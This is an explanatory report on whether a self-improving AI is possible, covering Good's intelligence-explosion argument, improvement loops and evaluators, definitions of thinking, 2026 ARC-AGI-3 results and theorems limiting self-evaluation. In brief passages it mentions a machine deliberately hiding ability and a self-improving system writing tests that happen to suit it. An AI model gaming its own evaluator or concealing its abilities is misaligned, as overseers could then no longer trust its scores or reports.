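# Whether a self-evolving artificial intelligence is possible, and what "thinking" means in that claim

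## What the claim says and how self-improvement works

A self-evolving artificial intelligence is an AI system that generates, tests and adopts changes to itself, or to its successor, over several rounds. Researchers usually call the idea recursive self-improvement, which adds the condition that a gain must also increase the ability to make further gains. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer and was speculative for most of that time. Several leading AI companies now say that they are close to some version of it, but they define it differently. Some count any contribution by an AI to improving a model, while others count only an AI that does the whole job by itself, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. A person could reasonably think that AI already contributes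 to improving models routinely but is far from doing the whole job alone.

### From Turing's child machine to Good's explosion

The mathematician Turing (1950) came to the subject by considering how much labour it would take to write a program by hand. In the paper that introduced his imitation game, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, he guessed that a program able to play well would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so at his rate sixty people would need fifty years, even if they discarded none of their work.

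To avoid this, Turing proposed writing a far simpler program, a "child machine", and teaching it. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, then build another and compare. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it.

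In that scheme, a person does the improving. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing wrote that the machine could help write its own programs, predict the effect of alterations in its own structure, and change its programs after observing its own results. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". He also asked, but did not answer, whether a machine could be "supercritical", meaning that one idea could set off a whole theory in it, as he thought happens in a few minds. In most minds, he thought, an idea prompts on average less than one idea in reply, and the disturbance dies away, as it does when a neutron enters an atomic pile that is too small.

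The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, made the argument that people still discuss. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. The version of his argument below adds the steps that Good left unstated and that the philosopher Chalmers (2010) spelled out in *The Singularity*.

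1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine will be better than people at designing machines.
4. People designed it, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same goes for that next machine, and the one after, and each of them does what it can.
6. So there will be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence will fall far behind.

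Step 3 follows almost by definition from the first two steps, but step 5 does not, although Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably". A machine that beats its makers at design may still produce only a slightly better machine, which produces one that is better by less. Good needed to assume what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers names three ways it could fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers.

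If every generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than tenfold in twenty-five generations. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, and the total gain never passes about 21 percent, however many generations follow. In both cases every machine designs a better machine than itself, but only the first case produces anything like an explosion.

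Step 1, however, is stronger than the argument requires. Chalmers points out that the process could in principle start well below human level if some system could improve itself or design better successors, though he was not sure that any such system existed. This lower starting point means that researchers can look for the self-improvement loop before anyone builds an ultraintelligent machine.

### The parts of a present-day system

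A *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its *weights* are the numbers inside it that determine how it responds, and a large model has billions of them. *Training* sets the weights. A program repeatedly gives the model examples or tasks, measures how far its outputs fall short, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Developers then usually freeze the weights and put the model to use. *Compute* is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. A large language model, the kind behind current chatbots, is a model trained mainly on text.

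A model on its own takes an input and returns an output once. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word *agent* only for a model that runs in a loop. The model takes in the state of some files or a web page, chooses an action, sees the result and repeats these steps until it meets a stopping condition. The *harness* is everything around the model that makes this loop run, including the standing instructions (the prompts), the tools, the memory and the code that connects them. A harness is mostly ordinary text and code, so an agent that can edit files can edit its own harness.

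The last part is the *evaluator*, which scores proposed changes. It can be a proof checker, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid; a test suite, which runs a program and compares its results with the correct ones; a learned judge, which is another model that rates outputs; or a person. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, since "better" can only mean better by some evaluator's measure. If the measure is poor, the system gets better at something other than what its makers intended.

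Turing asked how a machine can change its rules if those rules describe everything it will ever do. He replied that the rules that change are lesser ones, valid only temporarily, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In a present-day model, the training procedure normally corresponds to the constitution, and it governs how the weights change. In more ambitious versions of self-improvement, the system also changes the training procedure.

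### One round of the loop

Suppose an agent repairs faults in software, and its evaluator is a set of a hundred faulty programs with tests that show whether a repair works. The present version repairs forty. A round then goes like this:

1. **Propose.** The agent reads the records of its failures, notices that it often submits repairs without running them, and drafts a new instruction for its harness: run the program before submitting.
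2. **Test.** A copy of the agent with the new instruction attempts the same hundred programs and repairs forty-six.
3. **Keep or discard.** Forty-six beats forty, so the copy replaces the original. Had it scored thirty-eight, the old version would have stayed.
4. **Repeat.** The next round starts from whichever version survived.

A difference of six in a hundred is small enough to be due to chance, and a loop that tries many changes and keeps the highest scorer will keep some that scored well only by luck. A careful designer therefore repeats the test, or holds back a second set of programs that the loop does not use.

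Whether this self-improvement is recursive depends on step 1. The new version repairs more programs, and if it also writes better proposals for changing itself, the next gain should come more easily. Otherwise, the loop will work through the easy fixes and slow down. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) makes the same distinction in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, where a recursively improving system has to get "better at getting better". His counterexample is a program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own code. Each pass is a real self-improvement, but the first might make the program 20 percent more efficient and the second 3 percent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain.

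### What a system can change

Changing an instruction in the harness takes fewer resources than many of the other options. Chen and colleagues sort the changes a system makes while in use by how long they last, and deeper changes can usefully be sorted the same way.

| What changes | Example | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An answer | The model criticises its draft and rewrites it | Until the task ends |
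| The harness | A new instruction, tool or stored note | Until a later edit removes it |
| The weights | Further training on examples that the model produced | As long as that model is in use; for one session if the system adjusts its weights only for the job in hand |
| The evaluator | A harder test suite or a retrained judge | Through every later round that it scores |
| The training method | A new rule for choosing examples or adjusting weights | In every model that developers train that way |
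| The architecture | A different arrangement of the model's internal parts | In every model with that design |
| The chips | A faster circuit layout | As long as the hardware is in service |

Changes near the top of the table are quick to test. Testing a rewritten answer takes seconds, but testing a new architecture requires training at least one new model, and testing a new chip requires manufacturing it. The time taken by one pass through the loop is its *generation time*, which varies enormously between rows.

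Almost any system performs better with more memory or faster processors, but Yampolskiy does not count adding more of the same hardware as self-improvement, because it does not make the system better at improving itself. The system would have to engineer a faster type of memory, not just buy more of the type it has.

In the lower rows, the "self" in self-improvement applies only loosely, because the result is a new system and the old one may keep running unchanged. Yampolskiy observes that even a system that only edits its own code may replace most of it over successive rewrites, leaving little of the original "self". The computer scientist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines the process as an AI designing and creating a better AI, which then does the same. Good's argument works this way too, and this report counts designing a successor as self-improvement,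 provided the successor is better. Using an ordinary user's account, Conitzer asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and tested a variety of them, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far less capable than the AI that trained it, which Conitzer attributes largely to scale, since an ordinary user gets little compute. The trial is stronger evidence that an AI can carry out the steps of building a model than that it can improve on itself.

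Changing the evaluator differs in kind from the other changes in the table. As long as the evaluator stays fixed, version ten and version one can be judged by the same standard. Chen and colleagues use the term *bounded self-refinement* for improvement against a fixed evaluator that comes from outside the system. The software agent above is an example, and once it repairs all hundred programs, its evaluator can no longer measure any progress. In *open-ended self-improvement*, the system also changes the standard or the method by which it judges improvement. It might write harder tests for itself and keep improving, but its scores would also rise if it wrote tests that happened to suit it. Nearly all the papers in the survey study the bounded kind, usually with an automatic score and a person who audits the outcome. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that work inside the leading companies is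 visible only as far as those companies publish it.

### Three claims of different strength

The **weak claim** is that AI can help improve AI. People may still choose the goal, check the work and make every important decision.

The **compounding claim** is that gains lead to further gains strongly enough to sustain acceleration. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) frames this as a question about returns on reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a system gets when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself. The *feedback strength* is that amount, after allowing for the fact that later improvements may be harder to find. Like Turing, Yudkowsky illustrates it with an atomic pile, where the corresponding number is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out, and Yudkowsky calls the AI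 equivalent a "fizzle". He calls the AI equivalent of a number slightly above one "combustion", in which the whole economy gradually speeds up, and that of a number far above one an explosion.

The pile also shows why generation time matters. The first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a neutron multiplication factor of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same factor, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. He does not offer the pile as evidence about AI, and it isn't evidence, because physicists could calculate the factor for uranium, while he concedes that nobody understands comparably well how hard it is to improve a mind.

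The most demanding part of the compounding claim is that the acceleration must be sustained. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that the world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and that a well-known model of the period predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Progress in AI could likewise accelerate for a few years and then level off.

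The **autonomous claim** is that the process can run with little or no human direction. People can keep several jobs in the loop, and Conitzer describes a working group of researchers that soon had to ask which of those jobs matter. Does the process still count as autonomous if people carry out some of the steps, only supply hardware, or approve what the AI proposes? *Direction-setting*, or research taste, means choosing which problems deserve work, and it is harder to hand over to a test suite than the other jobs. An AI that runs every experiment itself, but from a list that people wrote, does not yet satisfy the autonomous claim.

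The second and third of these, autonomy and compounding, can each occur without the other, so the three are not successive stages. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program could run all night unsupervised and still stop improving. Improvement could also compound in a laboratory where people approve every change by hand, with each round arriving sooner than the last.

### What "possible" can mean

Calling a self-evolving AI "technically possible" may mean that nothing in logic or physics rules it out, which is an easy standard to meet. Chalmers grants that physical limits prevent endless improvement, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits, which would leave a lot of room for intelligence above the human level.

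They may instead mean that engineers could build it with methods they know. This test is much stricter, and Yampolskiy gives an example that passes only the first test. A program could search all possible source code up to some length and adopt a version that it can prove is an improvement. The search is guaranteed to find a better version if one exists, but no real computer could finish it. The practical alternative is a system with enough scientific skill to engineer and test its own replacement. In 2015, Yampolskiy considered it the field's fundamental open problem whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable one, and he knew of no working example.

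Or they may mean that it is already happening. The weak claim is true. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code behind the next. The other two claims need different evidence, about whether the gains speed up over many rounds and who directs the process. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion rests on assumptions about growth that its leading philosophical defenders have not adequately supported. He holds that a claim of sustained, extremely fast growth starts out improbable, and that showing such growth to be physically possible is not enough to make the claim credible. He does not argue that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible.

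## What thinking would have to mean

A common objection to self-evolving AI is that machines do not really think. The objection is hard to assess because "thinking" has several meanings, and a machine can do well by one and badly by another. One way to sort these meanings is to ask whether the improvement loop would stop if a machine lacked that kind of thinking. Some kinds matter a great deal for other reasons but would make no difference to the loop.

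### Passing for a person

Turing regarded "Can machines think?" as too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked how often the interrogator would guess wrong if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

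Machines have since done better than that. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat with a person and a language model simultaneously for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when its instructions gave it a persona to play, and 36 percent of the time when they did not. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so a short text about how to behave made the difference between passing and failing. It is hard to see why that text would change how well GPT-4.5 can design a language model.

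Turing noticed that imitating a person can mean hiding an ability. A machine that answered a hard sum instantly and correctly would reveal that it was a machine, so a good player would make deliberate mistakes. Lacking a human manner would not stop the self-improvement loop, although having one might help a machine get approval, money or computers from people. If the interrogators were AI researchers with months to spare, they could ask for a better training method and try it out. A machine that passed would have shown something relevant, but it would have passed because it was good at research.

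### Understanding and consciousness

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could give all the right answers and understand nothing. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the rules, which identify symbols only by their shape, to choose which symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of it means. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their shape alone, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

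According to the best-known response, the systems reply, the man is like one component of a computer. He need not understand Chinese himself, because the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book and symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that the man would be running a second mind whose thoughts he cannot access, so his failure to understand Chinese is little evidence about what that mind understands. Testing the room's answers could not settle the dispute, because both sides already agree on what the answers would be.

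That agreement is enough for the loop. Suppose the rule book lets the man answer like a Chinese speaker who is also an excellent programmer, and the people outside ask for a better rule book. He copies out pages of symbols he cannot read, someone puts the pages into a second room, and the second room gives better answers than the first. This can go on as long as the rule books keep improving, whether or not anything in the rooms understands Chinese.

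Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. This is a good reply to the claim that simulating a mind must produce one. Designing software is different, though, because the product is itself made of symbols. A program that trains a model in half the time does so whether or not its author understood it. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is a deep problem, but he set it aside when he analysed Good's argument. For that purpose, he defined intelligence by what a system outputs and would output in other circumstances. He argued that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they had no experiences.

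If Searle's argument is sound, it does support other important conclusions. A machine's fluent talk about its feelings would be no evidence that it has any. A long series of self-improving machines could end in one that outperforms people at everything and has no inner life. Whether such machines are conscious heavily affects whether it would be wrong to switch one off, whether a future full of them would contain anything of value, and whether to call the process the evolution of a mind.

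Searle went further in a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He wrote that superintelligent computers rising up and killing us is not a real danger, because computers have no motivation or agency of their own. He was inferring that a computer without a mind poses no threat, which the Chinese room argument does not support. A chess program does not want to win, in Searle's sense, but it still wins because it picks winning moves.

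An argument about consciousness could bear on whether the self-improvement loop is possible if it showed that consciousness has an effect on research that no program can reproduce. Machines without consciousness would then do worse research, and the difference would eventually be visible in their results. The Lucas–Penrose argument makes a claim of this kind about mathematical insight. The Chinese room argument cannot, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a person's.

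### Succeeding widely and learning efficiently

Two definitions from within computer science avoid the question of inner life altogether. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum taken over every environment μ in the set E

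- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence score.
- μ is one environment, which responds to the agent's actions and hands out rewards. A game of chess is an environment, and so is a maze.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total in any one of them is at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
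- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long counts about a million times as much toward the score as one whose shortest program is 30 bits long. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score, cannot run on any computer.

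In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter both worked on, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the measure as a guide and define their terms informally. For them, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence is a system that, on virtually any task, reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on that one problem with the technology of 2010. They also note that the formula applies to a learner over its whole lifetime. AIXI should therefore be compared with an architecture together with its training method, rather than with a finished model whose weights are frozen.

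The loop could continue without success of this breadth. A machine that was superb at AI research and poor at everything else could still design its successor. It would get a low score because an environment that contained AI research, with its computers, code and data, would presumably need a very long program, and so would have a minute weight in the sum. Breadth would matter more for what happens afterwards, such as whether the improved machine could also run a chip factory or a pharmaceutical laboratory. Breadth could also help the research indirectly, since AI research borrows from mathematics, engineering and other fields.

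The other definition concerns learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the outset, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, other things being equal.

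AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go, shows how far a system can get with a great deal of experience. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, it played itself millions of times and beat earlier versions that had already defeated the best human players. It needed far more games than a person could play, but each game took little time and computing power, and it finished in days. An inefficient learner could likewise keep an improvement loop going wherever trials are this easy to run. But when a single trial means training a large model for weeks, an inefficient learner may run out of money before it finds the next improvement. Efficient learning is therefore closer to a requirement than anything considered so far. Without it, the feedback would weaken, and in some areas of research the loop might in practice stop.

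### Competence at AI research

Good's ultraintelligent machine beats people at every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only one of those activities, the design of machines. A machine that was better than anyone at designing AI could design a better designer even if it were useless at law, poetry and small talk. Being better than anyone at those other activities would not let it do this if it could not design AI.

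This competence has three parts, and they fail differently. Researchers have to generate ideas, judge which ones are good, and set a direction.

A system that generates poor ideas can still improve if each one takes little effort to test, as evolution does with random mutations, but poor judgement is a more serious problem. Suppose one proposed change in fifty is an improvement and the rest are bad, meaning useless or harmful. A judge that accepts 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones will accept 18 good changes and 98 bad ones out of a thousand proposals. Doubling the share of good ideas gives 36 good changes and 96 bad ones, so most of what the system adopts is still bad. If the judge instead accepts only 1% of the bad changes, the original proposals yield the same 18 good changes and about 10 bad ones. In this example better judgement helps more than better ideas, and without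 any judgement the system would change from round to round without improving.

An outside evaluator such as a test suite can supply part of the judgement. It helps much less in deciding whether a surprising result matters, or whether a trick that works on a small model will work on one a thousand times larger. A researcher often has to decide such things before running the experiment.

If a machine could not set directions, the loop would continue with people choosing the problems, and only the claim that the loop is autonomous would have to be false. People could also slow the loop down. If the machine takes a day to run its experiments and people take a week to decide what to try next, making the machine ten times as fast shortens each round from eight days to just over seven.

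According to Scientific American, AI systems at the time still relied on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes counted as progress. Those tasks involve at least some of each part. The article came out before the strongest models of 2026 and may already understate what AI can do in experiment design. But these are still the abilities to look for in the evidence, and a machine could have them without acting like a human, being conscious or having wide general knowledge.

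### Do reasoning models reason?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Whether this working counts as thinking became a public dispute in June 2025, when researchers at Apple released the paper *The Illusion of Thinking*. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 discs need 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom.

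On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models, or better. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but past a certain difficulty both kinds solved almost none of the puzzles. The reasoning models wrote out more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, then began to write less as they neared that point, although they had room for more. The researchers then put the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, so a model only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same difficulty. They concluded that these models are fundamentally limited in exact computation.

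The most widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Alex Lawsen, who listed the AI model Claude Opus as his co-author. Lawsen objected that the larger Hanoi puzzles required more moves than the models' output limits allowed, and that some models had printed a note to that effect and stopped. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the solution, models did well on a puzzle with 15 discs. He also pointed out, correctly, that Apple's river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models as failing for not solving an unsolvable puzzle. Lawsen later described the paper as a joke that had got out of hand and admitted that it contained errors.

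The output limit does not explain all of the failures. The models could write up to about 64,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. At roughly ten tokens a move, a 15-disc solution would take over 300,000 tokens, but a 10-disc solution would take only about 10,000, and accuracy had already collapsed by then. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025), a follow-up, split the task into smaller steps to get around the limit and found that models still had trouble at about eight discs. When the same team used only solvable river puzzles, models solved cases with more than a hundred pairs.

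The Apple paper found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which made mistakes when following a long procedure by hand, but it overstated how general the weakness was. People would also make mistakes in a thousand consecutive moves. The weakness matters less for the loop than the paper's title suggests, because an agent doing AI research can write a program to do the repetitive part. It could still matter in long projects where each decision depends on the last and no program can take over.

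### The ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026

Chollet also co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes a series of tests based on his definition of intelligence. The third, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to find out by trial and error what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all of the games. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public to see how many actions they needed.

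The score depends on how many actions the AI takes. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline for each game is the second-best of ten first-time players. The test divides that player's number of actions by the AI's and squares the result, with a maximum of 100 percent for each level. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1 percent for the level. A score of 100 percent is therefore well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

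When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1 percent. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did no better, scoring 0.43 and 0.18 percent (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8 percent, and in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness.

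ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The reasoning effort setting controls how much working the model does.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
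|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did almost equally well at every effort setting when its earlier reasoning was preserved. When it wasn't, extra effort usually helped, probably because Astra had to rediscover what it had already worked out. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the weights were identical in both cases.

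Whether the higher score is fair depends on what the harness contains. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6, using a harness hand-built for one game, scored 97.1 percent on that game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. Most of the intelligence in that case came from the people who built the harness. Retained reasoning and condensed conversations, by contrast, are general-purpose features, and they had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games in OpenAI's own test. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, said such settings are acceptable if they are open to all users of the developer's service and nobody made them for the test, although they make companies harder to compare. The lower score is better for comparing models, but the higher one is arguably more informative about self-improvement,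 since an agent working on its successor would run in whatever harness suits it best.

Astra also learned the games in few moves. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected this efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines. In another harness, where Astra could run code, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs for finding routes, for combat, for moving patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened, which is a small version of generating ideas and judging them.

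The ARC-AGI-3 results call for caution. Chollet's definition counts everything a system has been through, but the number of actions in a game leaves out whatever the model met in training. The format of ARC-AGI-3 was already public when Anthropic developed Opus 5, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on similar puzzles, though nothing shows that it used the actual ones. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out later. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index and worse at scientific programming, which is much closer to AI research than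 guiding a figure through a maze is.

Cost is another gap between the AI and people. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, which would be about $139 a game even if it had covered all 135 games in the benchmark. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize regards Astra's result as real progress towards general ability but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. The player has to work out the goal, which the foundation calls goal-setting, but a designer chose that goal in advance and built a game in which it can be reached. A researcher who sets a direction has no such assurance and may spend a year on a problem that turns out to be uninteresting or unsolvable. The foundation is now considering how a future test could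 measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

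## What mathematics permits and forbids

None of the theorems that people have cited as proof that a program cannot improve itself proves this, so whether a machine can do AI research well enough to keep an improvement loop going is a question for experiments. The theorems do rule out certain guarantees, such as an automatic test that accepts every real improvement and nothing else. The lack of these guarantees matters most for a loop that runs without people.

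### A program can work on its own code

A program that rewrites itself seems to need a complete description of itself. That description would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that there is no such regress. Let f be any procedure that takes the text of one program and always finishes by producing the text of another. By Kleene's second recursion theorem, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e):

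φ_e = φ_f(e), where φ_e is the function that program e computes

A programmer can include the instruction "get my own source code" in any program. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own text. It stores a template of itself as data, and its instructions print the template with a copy of the template inserted. The same text serves both as instructions and as data, so the program doesn't need an infinite series of copies within copies.

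In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine that works the same way. It has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller that runs both and attaches the copy to the new machine. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, scores the result and outputs a modified version. The limit is needed because a simulation might otherwise never end, and the theorem covers only procedures that always finish.

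Self-reference is therefore no obstacle to self-improvement. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the modified version to be better.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, a report that dates from 2003, designed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worth making. It works like this:

1. The designer writes an initial program with two parts, a problem solver, which may be mediocre, and a proof searcher.
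2. The designer gives the searcher a set of axioms. These describe the hardware, the entire initial program, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, which is a number to maximise, such as total future reward.
3. The searcher goes through possible proofs systematically. It looks for a proof that switching to some new program now gives higher expected utility than leaving the current program running.
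4. When it finds one, the machine switches. The new program may differ in any part, including the proof searcher.

To pass the comparison in step 3, a rewrite must beat continuing to run the current program, which includes searching for better rewrites. Suppose there are 100 days left and the current solver earns 10 points a day. Rewrite A would earn 12 points a day but has no proof searcher. If the axioms imply that the current searcher will find a rewrite worth 20 points a day by tomorrow, then switching to A yields 1,200 points and waiting yields 1,990. The machine should wait, even though A is better than the current solver. Schmidhuber calls rewrites that pass this test globally optimal, because the machine cannot switch for a small gain when it could expect more from further searching. In *2006* (2007), an overview of the history and future of AI, he notes that even rewrites that destroy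 the proof searcher are globally optimal if they pass.

If the axioms are true, every rewrite is a real improvement by the measure the designer chose, a property called soundness. But nothing guarantees that the first rewrite will come soon, or at all. Suppose the shortest suitable proof were 100 bits long, or about a dozen characters. There are about 10^30 strings of that length, and a searcher that tried them blindly at a billion billion a second would need up to 40,000 years. Schmidhuber's searcher is more efficient because it tests programs that generate proofs, but useful proofs about real software would also be far longer.

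Some improvements cannot be proved to be improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that any machine that needs such a proof before it rewrites itself will miss infinitely many of them. To prove that a new version beats the old one, the machine may have to prove that the old one would run forever without giving an answer, and no fixed set of axioms can prove this for every program that does run forever. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber wrote that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people will not find one either. That is true if "useful" means provably useful, but engineers adopt most changes because they did well in tests. For this reason, the later Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proofs.

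### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Rice generalised this in 1953. He proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property. Being better than the current version is usually a property of this kind.

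Moser and colleagues apply this to the evaluator in an improvement loop. They require the evaluator to always stop with a verdict, accept every improvement and reject every other change. No program can do all of this. For the proof, suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise, and that the current version scores 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a candidate that gets its own code, runs the evaluator on itself, and outputs 0 if the evaluator accepts it and 1 if the evaluator rejects it. The evaluator is wrong in both cases, because it either accepts a candidate that scores no better than the current version or rejects one that scores higher.

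Several ways around this also fail. Letting the evaluator flip coins and err up to a third of the time does not help, because another program could simulate every possible sequence of flips and get a perfect evaluator, which cannot exist. Hiding the evaluator's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists. Requiring only that the system find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one does not help either.

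If the evaluator considers a fixed number of candidates and runs each for at most a fixed number of steps, it can correctly determine every candidate's time-limited score. The troublesome candidate can't defeat this evaluator because it would have to run the whole evaluator inside itself, which takes longer than the limit allows. Most real improvement loops already use such limits.

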